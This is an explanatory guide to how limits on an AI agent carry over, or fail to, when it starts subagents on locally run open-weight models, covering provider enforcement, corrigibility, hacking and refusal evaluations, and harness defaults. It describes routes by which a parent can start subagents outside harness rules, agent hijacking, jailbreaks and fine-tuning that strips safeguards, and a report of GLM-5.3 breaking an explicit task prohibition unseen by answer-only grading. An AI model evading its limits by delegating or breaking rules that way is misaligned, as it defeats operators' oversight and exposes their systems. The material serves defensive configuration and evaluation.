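# Keeping constraints in force when AI agents start subagents on locally run open-weight models

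## What a provider enforces and what a local subagent leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program, called the harness, that lets it act. A model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness gives it tools for reading files, running commands, searching the web or starting another agent. *How tool use works*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that the model outputs a structured request, ordinary code carries it out, and the result is added to the conversation, where it informs the model's next request.

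An agent, called the parent, can start another agent, called a subagent, and give it a task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work, a subagent has its own instructions, tools, permissions and context window, which is the text a model can work from at one time. According to Anthropic, the subagent returns a summary to the main conversation when it finishes.

The model itself consists of weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model, which runs on their servers and receives customers' requests over the internet. Such a company is a provider, and a model accessed this way is a hosted model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. To run it locally, a user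 copies the weights to their own machine, loads them into memory (usually a graphics card's) and starts a small server program that passes requests to the model. After the download, requests don't have to go over the internet.

An open-weight model doesn't have to run locally. The developers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, also sell hosted access to them, and a customer who buys that access still has a provider.

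### A log-analysis job on one server

Suppose a software team uses a coding agent. A provider hosts the agent's model, but its harness runs on the team's own server, which has one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The agent can run shell commands and has a token for the team's code repository, a string that grants access to anyone who presents it. One night the automated tests fail and produce a very large volume of logs. Instead of reading them itself, the parent agent starts an open-weight model on the graphics card, tells it to find the cause of the failure, and waits for a short answer.

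The job needs read access to one directory of logs, but no network connection or repository token. The set-up determines whether the local subagent gets only that access. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* points out that an agent with a shell can run any command its user could run. A program the agent starts may begin with the same access.

The team's reasons for this arrangement are probably ordinary. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, says that lower cost, data privacy and greater control drive the adoption of open-weight models, and that many organisations do not address the risks. Moto (2026) gives a first-hand account in *Why I Routed My Sub-Agents to Ollama*, a post from the firm West AI Labs. The main session stayed on a hosted Claude model, while research, summarising and periodic background jobs moved to a 70-billion-parameter Llama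 model on a machine the firm already owned. Changing the configuration took five minutes. The post's reasons include zero marginal cost and freedom from rate limits, outages and price changes. It also lists the need to stay "policy-compliant" as one of the dependencies of using a hosted model. An operator with no bad purpose can therefore see provider enforcement as a burden, and remove it by moving to a local model that also saves money.

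Cost is the weakest of these reasons to run an open-weight model locally rather than through a provider. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, reports that a long test run cost roughly $85 on two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those were list prices for hosted access, so much of the saving is available without local hardware. Privacy and independence are harder to get from a provider. AISI notes that a privately hosted model sends no data back to its developer, and nobody else can change or retire it.

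### What the provider does, function by function

A provider can enforce constraints on a hosted model because every request passes through a machine the provider controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews the safeguards that depend on this control and finds that they become ineffective once the weights are public.

The provider's other functions depend on its usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, and it makes users responsible for the agents they deploy, including what those agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". On a plain reading, the software team answers to Anthropic for its hosted parent's decision to start a local model. It is less clear whether the team also answers for everything the local model then does, and Anthropic would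 have little means of finding out what that was. The developer of an open-weight model can publish its own policy with the weights, but it can't observe how the model is used on a local machine, so it can enforce the policy only if it learns of a violation some other way and goes to court.

A provider can screen requests while the model is answering. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, separate models that check traffic for particular kinds of violation. When a classifier flags something, the company can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. A developer can release similar filters with open weights, and Casper and colleagues think they are valuable, but whoever runs the model can trivially switch them off. The team's server therefore screens requests only if the team installs filters and leaves them on.

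Logs let a provider review past activity. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier verdicts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justifies retention on the grounds that sophisticated misuse can spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately will miss it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same point about longer and more complex work.

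Hosted logging has exceptions, which narrow the contrast with local models. OpenAI and Anthropic both let some business customers opt out of retention. OpenAI then makes the customer responsible for its users' compliance. Under Anthropic's temporary version, its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. Anthropic's longer-term scheme stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse it and send any warnings to the customer. One party can therefore hold a log while another searches it for trouble. A local subagent can leave excellent logs on the team's disk, but no outside party examines them. Ollama, which makes a program for running models locally, states that it does not see the prompts or data of people who use it that way.

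Banning accounts is the bluntest way a provider can enforce its rules. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and that 1,700 of 52,000 appeals succeeded. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how much harm the bans prevented. A model on the team's graphics card has no account, so if Anthropic banned the team, the hosted parent model would stop responding but the local model would work as before.

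Patches and withdrawal come last because a provider uses them when it discovers a fault after release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the earlier version for all users after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can publish corrected weights and ask people to switch, but existing copies keep working and spreading. The operator of a local machine must hear about a patch, download it and install it.

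AISI's general conclusion is that monitoring, classifiers and bans cannot be "universally applied" once weights are public. That leaves room for a team to apply close equivalents on a particular machine, where it can screen, record, restrict and delete. But the team does so by choice and can stop at any time, with no second party to notice.

### Trained refusal travels, but anyone can alter it

One safeguard that comes with the downloaded weights is the model's training to decline certain requests, such as help with malicious code. A local copy of an unmodified model will therefore refuse much of what the same model refuses on a provider's server. An operator can test how much a given model refuses before relying on it.

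The habit lasts only while the weights stay unchanged, though, and on a local machine they can be changed. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for someone with access to the weights. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning, meaning additional training on a chosen set of examples, can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make this burdensome. They report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist that their makers modified to disable safeguards. A team that downloads a convenient copy from a public repository may therefore not be running the developer's release. Harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken safeguards too. If the software team trained its local model on old logs to make it better at the job, the team could unintentionally damage the model's refusals.

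Developers train refusals around general harms, so even intact refusals don't cover the team's own rules (do not push to the main branch, do not open the customer database). Those rules are not in the weights, and a request that breaks one can look innocent to a model that has never received the rule.

### What a provider can still see

A parent agent and its subagent can each run on a hosted or a local model, and at least one product supports every combination. According to Osaurus' *Subagents*, an agent in Osaurus, an assistant for Mac computers, can run on a local or a cloud model and hand work to a specialist on either. The three placements that matter here differ in how much passes through a provider's servers.

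| Placement | What a provider sees | What no provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted parent, local subagent | The parent's prompts and outputs, the task it hands over, the summary that comes back | Everything the subagent reads, runs and writes in between |
| Local parent, local subagent | Nothing from either model | The work of both |
| Local parent, hosted subagent | The task as the parent worded it, and each of the subagent's tool requests and results | The parent's own instructions, its other steps, and its use of the answer |

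The software team's server has a hosted parent and a local subagent. The harness runs on the server, but Anthropic's *Data usage* confirms that it sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network to the company's model. Anthropic therefore receives the parent's request to start a log reader and, some minutes later, the subagent's one-paragraph summary of a failed test. The subagent may have run forty commands in between, including one that opened the file holding the repository token. Nothing about that command reaches Anthropic unless the subagent mentions it in the summary or the parent later reads a record of the session into its own context.

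This gap is a by-product of harnesses keeping a subagent's steps out of the parent's conversation, where a long transcript would crowd out the main task. In Osaurus, for example, the subagent's inner steps never enter the parent's transcript. When one provider hosts both agents, it can still see those steps because the subagent's requests go to the same servers as the parent's. When the subagent runs locally, the provider receives only the summary that the subagent wrote.

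When both agents run on local models, no provider is involved and the operator's records are the only ones. The harness is still worth checking, because it may make its own network connections. For example, Claude Code's page-fetching tool sends the name of each website to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist, whichever provider serves the model, unless the user turns the check off.

A local parent with a hosted subagent is useful mainly as a contrast. The provider can enforce its rules in full on the subagent by screening it, logging it and closing the account that pays for it. But the provider judges only the piece of work it receives, and a parent on private hardware determines what that piece contains.

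### Constraint inheritance

Constraint inheritance requires every limit on a parent agent to bind the subagents it starts at least as tightly, so that the parent can't escape a limit by delegating. If the team's coding agent is barred from contacting outside servers, its log reader must be too. The log reader may well face further limits, such as having no token.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the incentives a rational agent would normally have to resist. Such a system tolerates attempts to alter it or switch it off, does not deceive its programmers, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it creates new subsystems, so any new agents it creates must be corrigible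 too.

The paper formalises this as a small problem about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent chooses actions that maximise the expected value of a utility function *U*. The programmers want a *U* that makes the agent shut down when somebody presses the button, gives it no reason to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise lets it pursue its normal goals. *U* must also favour building subagents and successors only insofar as they too obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all these conditions. They doubted that penalising the agent for building agents without shutdown buttons would work, because an agent that still has the underlying incentive will search for actions that the penalty's wording doesn't cover.

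Researchers have since made little headway in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible, according to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025). *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the condition on offspring as "corrigible progeny". It also proves that an agent that spawns other agents has a small chance of violating a safety condition if the errors in what it has learned and in how it plans stay small. The proof covers only agents built to a particular design, so it offers no assurance about an ordinary downloaded model.

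Constraint inheritance on the team's server is broader than the 2015 condition because it covers files, networks and credentials as well as shutdown. It is also more modest, since it does not require the parent to have an incentive to make its subagents obedient. An outer control, a limit that the operating system, network or hardware enforces from outside the model, can hold whatever the model's incentives are. Soares and colleagues would have found this unsatisfying as a general answer, because they thought it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could. They were worried about machines more capable than people, which might find a way around any barrier. That worry applies less to a subagent reading logs on a 24 GB card, but it grows with every stronger model that fits on the card.

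The 2015 analysis was too optimistic in listing the construction of new agents without shutdown buttons among the options that only a highly autonomous system would consider. Starting another agent is now a routine tool call, and a constraint can be lost without any agent intending to drop it. Suppose the team tells its coding agent never to touch the customer database. The agent writes a two-sentence task for the log reader and leaves the rule out because it seems to have nothing to do with logs. If the rule existed only in the parent's instructions, the subagent never received it. The omission does no harm if the server's file permissions and database passwords keep both programs out of the database.

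## Checking what the local model can do and what it refuses

File permissions keep the log reader out of the customer database only if it can't get around them, which usually requires exploiting a software flaw. Published tests of hacking ability therefore matter most to the team, because they indicate how strong the outer controls need to be. Refusal tests measure whether a model declines a harmful task that it could carry out. Several recent open-weight models are good at hacking and rarely refuse harmful tasks.

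### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

In July 2026 AISI measured how far two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed hosted models by looking for older hosted models that performed about as well. One set of tests consisted of 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest 8 call for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

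The other tests took place on simulated networks. The main one, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines, which an attacker must complete 32 steps to compromise. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. Across both kinds of test, the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

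AISI puts less weight on the network result because it comes from only a few networks and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may lose track of a long task. The simulated company also had nobody defending it. A full-length run on DeepSeek V4-Pro cost little more than a dollar, so price does little to limit the number of attempts.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, ran different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also estimates that the model's hacking ability is level with Opus 4.6. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of the program and the patch that fixes it, then writes the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that uses the flaw to gain some degree of control. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the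 available marks, Opus 4.8 earned 38.1% and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, earned 57.2%. Neither agency sells AI models, but CAISI frames its results as a contest between American and Chinese models, which is a reason to value AISI's agreement.

The two agencies then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be released. Their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten runs. This shows that the model can do it, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the top level,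 which means being able to run any code on the target. The leading models reached that level on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that its developer, Z.ai, trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities and held back the weights for two weeks while strengthening the safeguards. In September, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), came out later that month. Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) gives its main figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. That difference is too small to rank the two models. On a second test, of 100 tasks using open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full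 control in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero.

Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its chief executive argues for caution about open weights. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) describes the commercial interests in this dispute as substantial. Nvidia has an interest on the other side, since its chief executive wants more open American models and it sells the chips that run them. Anthropic's capability findings do have outside support. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

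*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multistage attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular gains from concern about AI attacks, but a report that the model never completed the other ten scenarios is hardly alarmist.

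GLM-5.3 has not closed the gap, because hosted models have improved too. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier. That estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, which used its own index, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown since AISI measured it.

None of these models would fit on the team's 24 GB card. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors with far more memory. The team will use a smaller model to read its logs, one these agencies have probably never tested. The published results are therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on what that model can do now. The limit will rise as developers fit more ability into small models.

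### What the models refuse

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests in a test of single questions, but never refused when it worked as an agent on exploit-building tasks. The first test used 30 questions, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model held up moderately well even against publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusals. The second test used ten tasks, with up to 300 turns for each.

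SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues against releasing dangerous capabilities openly, so the organisation has an interest in this result, but CAISI's second test supports the finding on hacking.

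| Who tested | Model | What they asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 questions with a stated malicious purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-building tasks, done as an agent | Refused none |
| SaferAI, reported by The Next Web | GLM-5.2 | Offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Refused occasionally and inconsistently |
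| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Exploit building and a simulated network attack | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |
| Irregular, reported by Pogorelec | GLM-5.3 | 13 multistage attack scenarios | Refused none |
| Anthropic, in Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Simulated misuse, with simple techniques for getting past safeguards | Safeguards failed 64% to 100% of the time |

The difference matters for delegation because a parent agent usually gives its subagent a short technical task without the reason, which is the kind of request these models accept. If planted instructions had turned the parent agent against the team, the log-reading subagent would probably receive something like "find out which services on this machine accept the attached token", with no hint of bad intent.

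Hosted models did better. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. Part of this advantage comes from safeguards on the provider's servers. CAISI left the American companies' classifiers on when it tested safeguards, so it compared weights alone with a whole service. That is the right comparison for the team because it shows what changes when a job moves from the hosted parent to the local subagent. Z.ai had similar layers for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen list systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks, but only the training is in the weights.

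Safeguards on hosted models also fail, though the provider can patch the model afterwards. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request.

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 obeys a restriction while doing permitted work, which is closer to the team's problem than refusal is. It had planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which no rule forbade. Irregular then ran separate tests that explicitly prohibited outputting code reproduced from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way, so a grader who checked only the answers would have missed the violations. This is evidence about one model and one kind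 of rule, but it counts against relying on an instruction such as "read only the test logs" to restrict a subagent.

Attackers can also hide instructions in the material a subagent reads, which is known as agent hijacking. CAISI hid 31 publicly available attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept adapting its attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than other open-weight models but not as well as the American closed ones. These results are encouraging for a subagent that reads logs, since logs often contain text written by outsiders, including error messages from other people's software. However, CAISI did not test log files, and a smaller model may be easier to hijack.

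### Refusals after someone changes the weights

All the refusal results above are for the weights as their developer published them. CAISI did not test any version with the safeguards removed, and it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

Refusal training is fragile because it affects when a model uses its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. If later training disrupts the refusals, the model can still do the harmful task. A good score on a refusal test is therefore evidence only about the model files that were tested.

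Researchers have tried two ways of making safeguards last longer. The first keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. When they then tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training could withstand. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

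The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in a prompt, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limit for agents, which spend most of their time reading material from other people or programs. Filtering protects much less if the model can browse the web than if it has no network connection. It also probably suits hacking less well than biology, because attackers and programmers need much of the same knowledge. A model that had never read about how programs break would be poor at explaining why a test failed.

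The second approach, tamper-resistant training, includes simulated attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined such claims and found that small changes in the test conditions could make the resistance disappear. Qi, Wei and colleagues warned that evaluations can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

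By 2026 this work had made tampering harder but had not prevented it, as Casper and colleagues also conclude. The added difficulty may do little to stop someone determined to misuse a model. It may help a well-meaning team more, because a safeguard that resists deliberate attack should also be more likely to survive training on old logs that is not meant to remove it.

An operator can also add a filter outside the model. The Next Web describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. The team could run it beside the log reader to check incoming tasks and outgoing answers.

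### The case that the alarm is overdone

In early October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the warnings about open weights had not come true. He said that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that its weights had been public for more than a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. He also said the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

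Later that month, a run of critical vulnerability disclosures was nicknamed "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) said that he largely stood by his earlier argument but was nervous. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software. He also pointed out that an attacker needs much more than an exploit. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to set up such a page and get people to visit it.

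Lambert is right that a prediction of disaster should count for less as time passes without one. But the lack of publicly attributed attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker who runs downloaded weights leaves no log with any provider, and investigators who see the attack may never learn which model helped. His point about the missing steps is also less reassuring for the team than for society at large, because a subagent with a shell on the team's server is already inside the network. The Last Ones also begins after the attacker has gained network access.

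A stronger argument for open weights is that refusals hinder defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository of open-weight models, suffered an intrusion in an incident that also involved OpenAI. The Next Web reports that after hosted models refused to analyse the attack, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to help defend itself. SaferAI's unfinished test of Claude Opus 4.7 suggests how such refusals can happen, since someone studying an attack has to ask many of the same questions as someone planning one.

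Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. They disagree about the balance of harm across society, and the Hugging Face case doesn't settle that. But it does show that a low refusal rate alone is no reason to reject a model. A team that sometimes has to analyse malicious code may reasonably prefer a model that will help, provided the outer controls would hold if that model attacked the server.

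### Choosing a model and recording the choice

Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows task restrictions before they give it more access or autonomy. A team can do this in six steps that also produce a record someone else could check.

1. Pick the least capable model that does the job. The team could collect twenty old test failures whose causes it already knows, try several small models on them, and take the weakest one that finds the causes reliably. Extra ability would add risk without making the answers more useful.

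2. Record where the weights came from and exactly which files they are. The entry should give the repository, the account that published the files, the version, the download date and a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. The team should compare its hashes with those the developer publishes, if there are any, and check them again whenever the model starts. A match proves that the files are the same ones, but not that they are safe.

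3. List every modification, including any fine-tuning and any quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that they take up less memory. CAISI ran a quantised version of GLM-5.2 and first reproduced two of the developer's benchmark scores to make sure that quantisation had not significantly degraded it. A team with a 24 GB card will often use a more heavily compressed copy made by a third party, so results for the original may not carry over.

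4. Record the settings. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model card, describes three levels of reasoning effort and says that the model uses the highest unless the operator explicitly asks for another. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 on mathematics fell by 5% to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A test under one set of settings is weak evidence about another.

5. Run tests that resemble the real job, and record the number of runs as well as the results. For the log reader, some runs should include a tempting file outside the permitted directory, and others should have instructions planted in the logs. Somebody should read the full record of commands, because a correct answer can hide a broken rule. Even 100 runs without a violation leave room for a true rate of about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With one job a night, that would be around eleven violations a year.

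6. Write down what the tests did not cover. The log reader's entry might say that nobody tested it with a network connection, with logs in other languages, against attacks that adapt to it, or on jobs lasting more than an hour. It should also say whether anyone has tested this exact copy for hacking ability. For a small, compressed model the honest answer will usually be no, and the team should then set its outer controls as if the model were as capable as the strongest tested model of similar size.

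The record describes one combination of files, settings and task. The team needs to repeat the tests and start a new entry if it updates the weights, trains the model further or gives the model a new kind of job.

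## Finding where subagents can start and what they inherit

A test record for one local model is of little use if the parent agent can start a different model, or the same one with wider access. The team therefore needs a list of every way its coding agent can start a local model and which of the parent's limits apply in each case.

### Routes to a local model

The most visible way to start a subagent is through the harness's own delegation tool. The parent agent outputs a request containing a task, and the harness creates the subagent, selects its model and gives it tools.

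A local model server such as Ollama is another place where subagents can start. It accepts requests on a numbered port of the machine, including those a harness sends for its subagents. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, part of the manual for the Hermes Agent harness, includes a sample configuration that runs every subagent on a coding model at an address on the user's machine. But any other program that can reach the port may be able to use the model too. If that program also carries out the commands in the model's replies, it has started an agent outside the harness.

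A parent with a shell can also start a subagent by running an ordinary program, such as a second harness or a script that loads the weights itself. The *Sub-agent tool reference* for OpenClaw, another open-source harness, instructs agents not to run OpenClaw's command-line program when their request for a persistent subagent fails. It cites the program's ten-minute time limit, not security. Still, the instruction would be unnecessary if a refusal from the delegation tool prevented agents from starting a subagent another way.

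Some starts are easy to miss because nobody asked for a subagent. In the ZeroClaw harness, a scheduled job can run as an agent and start its own subagent. Tool servers and hooks (scripts that a harness runs at fixed points) are ordinary programs, so they can call a model. Claude Code picks up new subagent definitions within seconds of the file being saved, so a parent that can write to the right folder can add a type of subagent the team has never reviewed.

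To compile the list, the team can:

- read the harness's configuration for model addresses and subagent definitions;
- check which programs are listening on the server's ports;
- search the disk for weight files and for programs that can load them;
- go through the scheduled jobs, tool servers and hooks.

It should repeat the search after installing software, because a new package can bring a new route with it.

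The harness's rules apply to the delegation tool because the harness itself carries out the request. It can refuse to start the subagent, or start it with fewer tools, regardless of what the parent model outputs. Anthropic states in the Claude Code manual that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules.

When the parent runs a shell command, the harness can judge it only by its text. Anthropic warns that a rule about a shell command covers the form Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. Similarly, a ban on reading a file applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to the shell commands it recognises, but not to a script that opens the file itself. If such a script starts a local subagent, the subagent has only the restrictions the script gives it, which may be none, though operating-system limits can still apply. For example, Anthropic says Claude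 Code's optional sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start.

### What four harnesses pass on

The defaults below come from Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* and *Sub-agent tool policy*, the Hermes manual, and ZeroClaw's *Delegation & SubAgents*. ZeroClaw has two rows because it has two delegation tools. One runs a copy of the parent, and the other passes the task to a different agent that the operator configured.

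| Harness | Subagent's default model | Can the parent choose another model? | Tools and permissions | Levels of subagents | Running at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The parent's | Yes, unless the operator prevents it | The parent's tools minus a short list; a definition can change them | 3 | 20 |
| OpenClaw | The parent's | Yes | The parent's policy, then further bans | 5 | 5 per parent, 8 overall |
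| Hermes Agent | The parent's | No | The parent's tools minus a short list | 1 | 10 |
| ZeroClaw, copy of the parent | The parent's | No | Same as the parent's | 1 | No figure given |
| ZeroClaw, different agent | That agent's own | Only by choosing a permitted agent | That agent's own, within the same risk profile | 3 | No figure given |

These defaults change quickly. In the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, a subagent could not start its own subagents unless the operator allowed it. By September, the default allowed five levels of delegation. A team that checked the setting in May and then updated the software could have gained four levels without editing its configuration.

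OpenClaw's pages also conflict on persistent subagents that the user can see and type to. The tool policy page applies the extra bans to them, while the November version of OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* exempts them. The software may have changed between the two, but an operator has to test the installed version to know whether the bans apply.

When the parent runs on a hosted model, the subagent's model setting determines whether the provider's enforcement covers the subagent. In OpenClaw, the operator can set a default model for subagents, but the parent can override it by naming another model in its request. Claude Code also gives priority to the parent's choice, but the operator can remove that choice with two environment variables, one that names the model and one that forces its use. Even then, a few kinds of subagent still run on the parent's model. In Hermes, the operator sets one model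 for all subagents, and the parent cannot change it unless the operator installs a plug-in that lets the parent choose from a prepared list.

If the model name in a request is invalid, OpenClaw runs the subagent on the default model and adds a warning to the result. A typo could therefore send a team's logs to a provider even though the team uses a local model to keep them private. Hermes is safer when one of its routing plug-ins fails, because it returns an error and starts no subagent.

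ZeroClaw's copying tool comes closest to constraint inheritance as defined earlier. The copy gets the parent's security policy, and its actions and spending count towards the parent's hourly and daily limits, so starting more copies doesn't raise those limits. ZeroClaw's code can also compare a changed policy with the parent's, field by field, and reject any that adds a privilege. A copy always uses the parent's model, so a parent on a hosted model can get a local subagent only through the tool for reaching a different agent. That tool is off by default and requires both agents to have the same risk profile, a named set of permissions.

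A subagent that inherits all its parent's limits can still have more access than it needs. The log reader needs one directory, while its parent can run commands and push code. ZeroClaw doesn't yet have a setting for giving a copy less access than its parent, and Hermes's delegation tool doesn't let the parent choose a smaller set of tools for a task. Nous Research's *Subagent Lifecycle API* describes a separate interface that lets other programs specify a smaller set and rejects any tools the parent lacks. With the delegation tool, the operator would have to restrict the parent too, or run the log reader from a separate, more limited session.

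Claude Code makes it easy to limit a subagent to certain tools, such as those for reading and searching files, by listing them in its definition file. However, a subagent with no tool list inherits everything available to subagents, and Claude Code ignores settings it doesn't recognise without reporting an error. If someone misspells the name of the setting that restricts the tools, the restriction has no effect.

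A definition can also give a subagent more freedom than its parent. It can put the subagent in a mode that accepts edits automatically, even when the main conversation asks for approval before each edit. It can also connect the subagent to tool servers that the main conversation can't use. The team should check for both settings in any definition file that comes with a code repository. But if the parent is in Claude Code's read-only plan mode, an ordinary subagent stays in that mode whatever its definition contains.

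OpenClaw has a deliberate exception of the same kind. An operator can ban an agent that receives outside requests from running commands or editing files, yet let it pass work to a coding agent that can do both. The parent can't grant this exception. It applies only to agents the operator has named, frees the coding agent only from the parent's own tool bans, and doesn't let the coding agent pass the permission on to a third agent.

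A strict reading of constraint inheritance forbids this arrangement, because the coding subagent can do things its parent may not. But the operator has authorised the subagent separately, and the arrangement keeps command execution away from the parent, which handles untrusted messages. A hostile message can still influence the subagent through the task the parent writes. An operator who uses this exception should record it as one, and should not assume that a ban on the parent covers everything the parent can cause.

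### A read-only parent whose subagent could edit files

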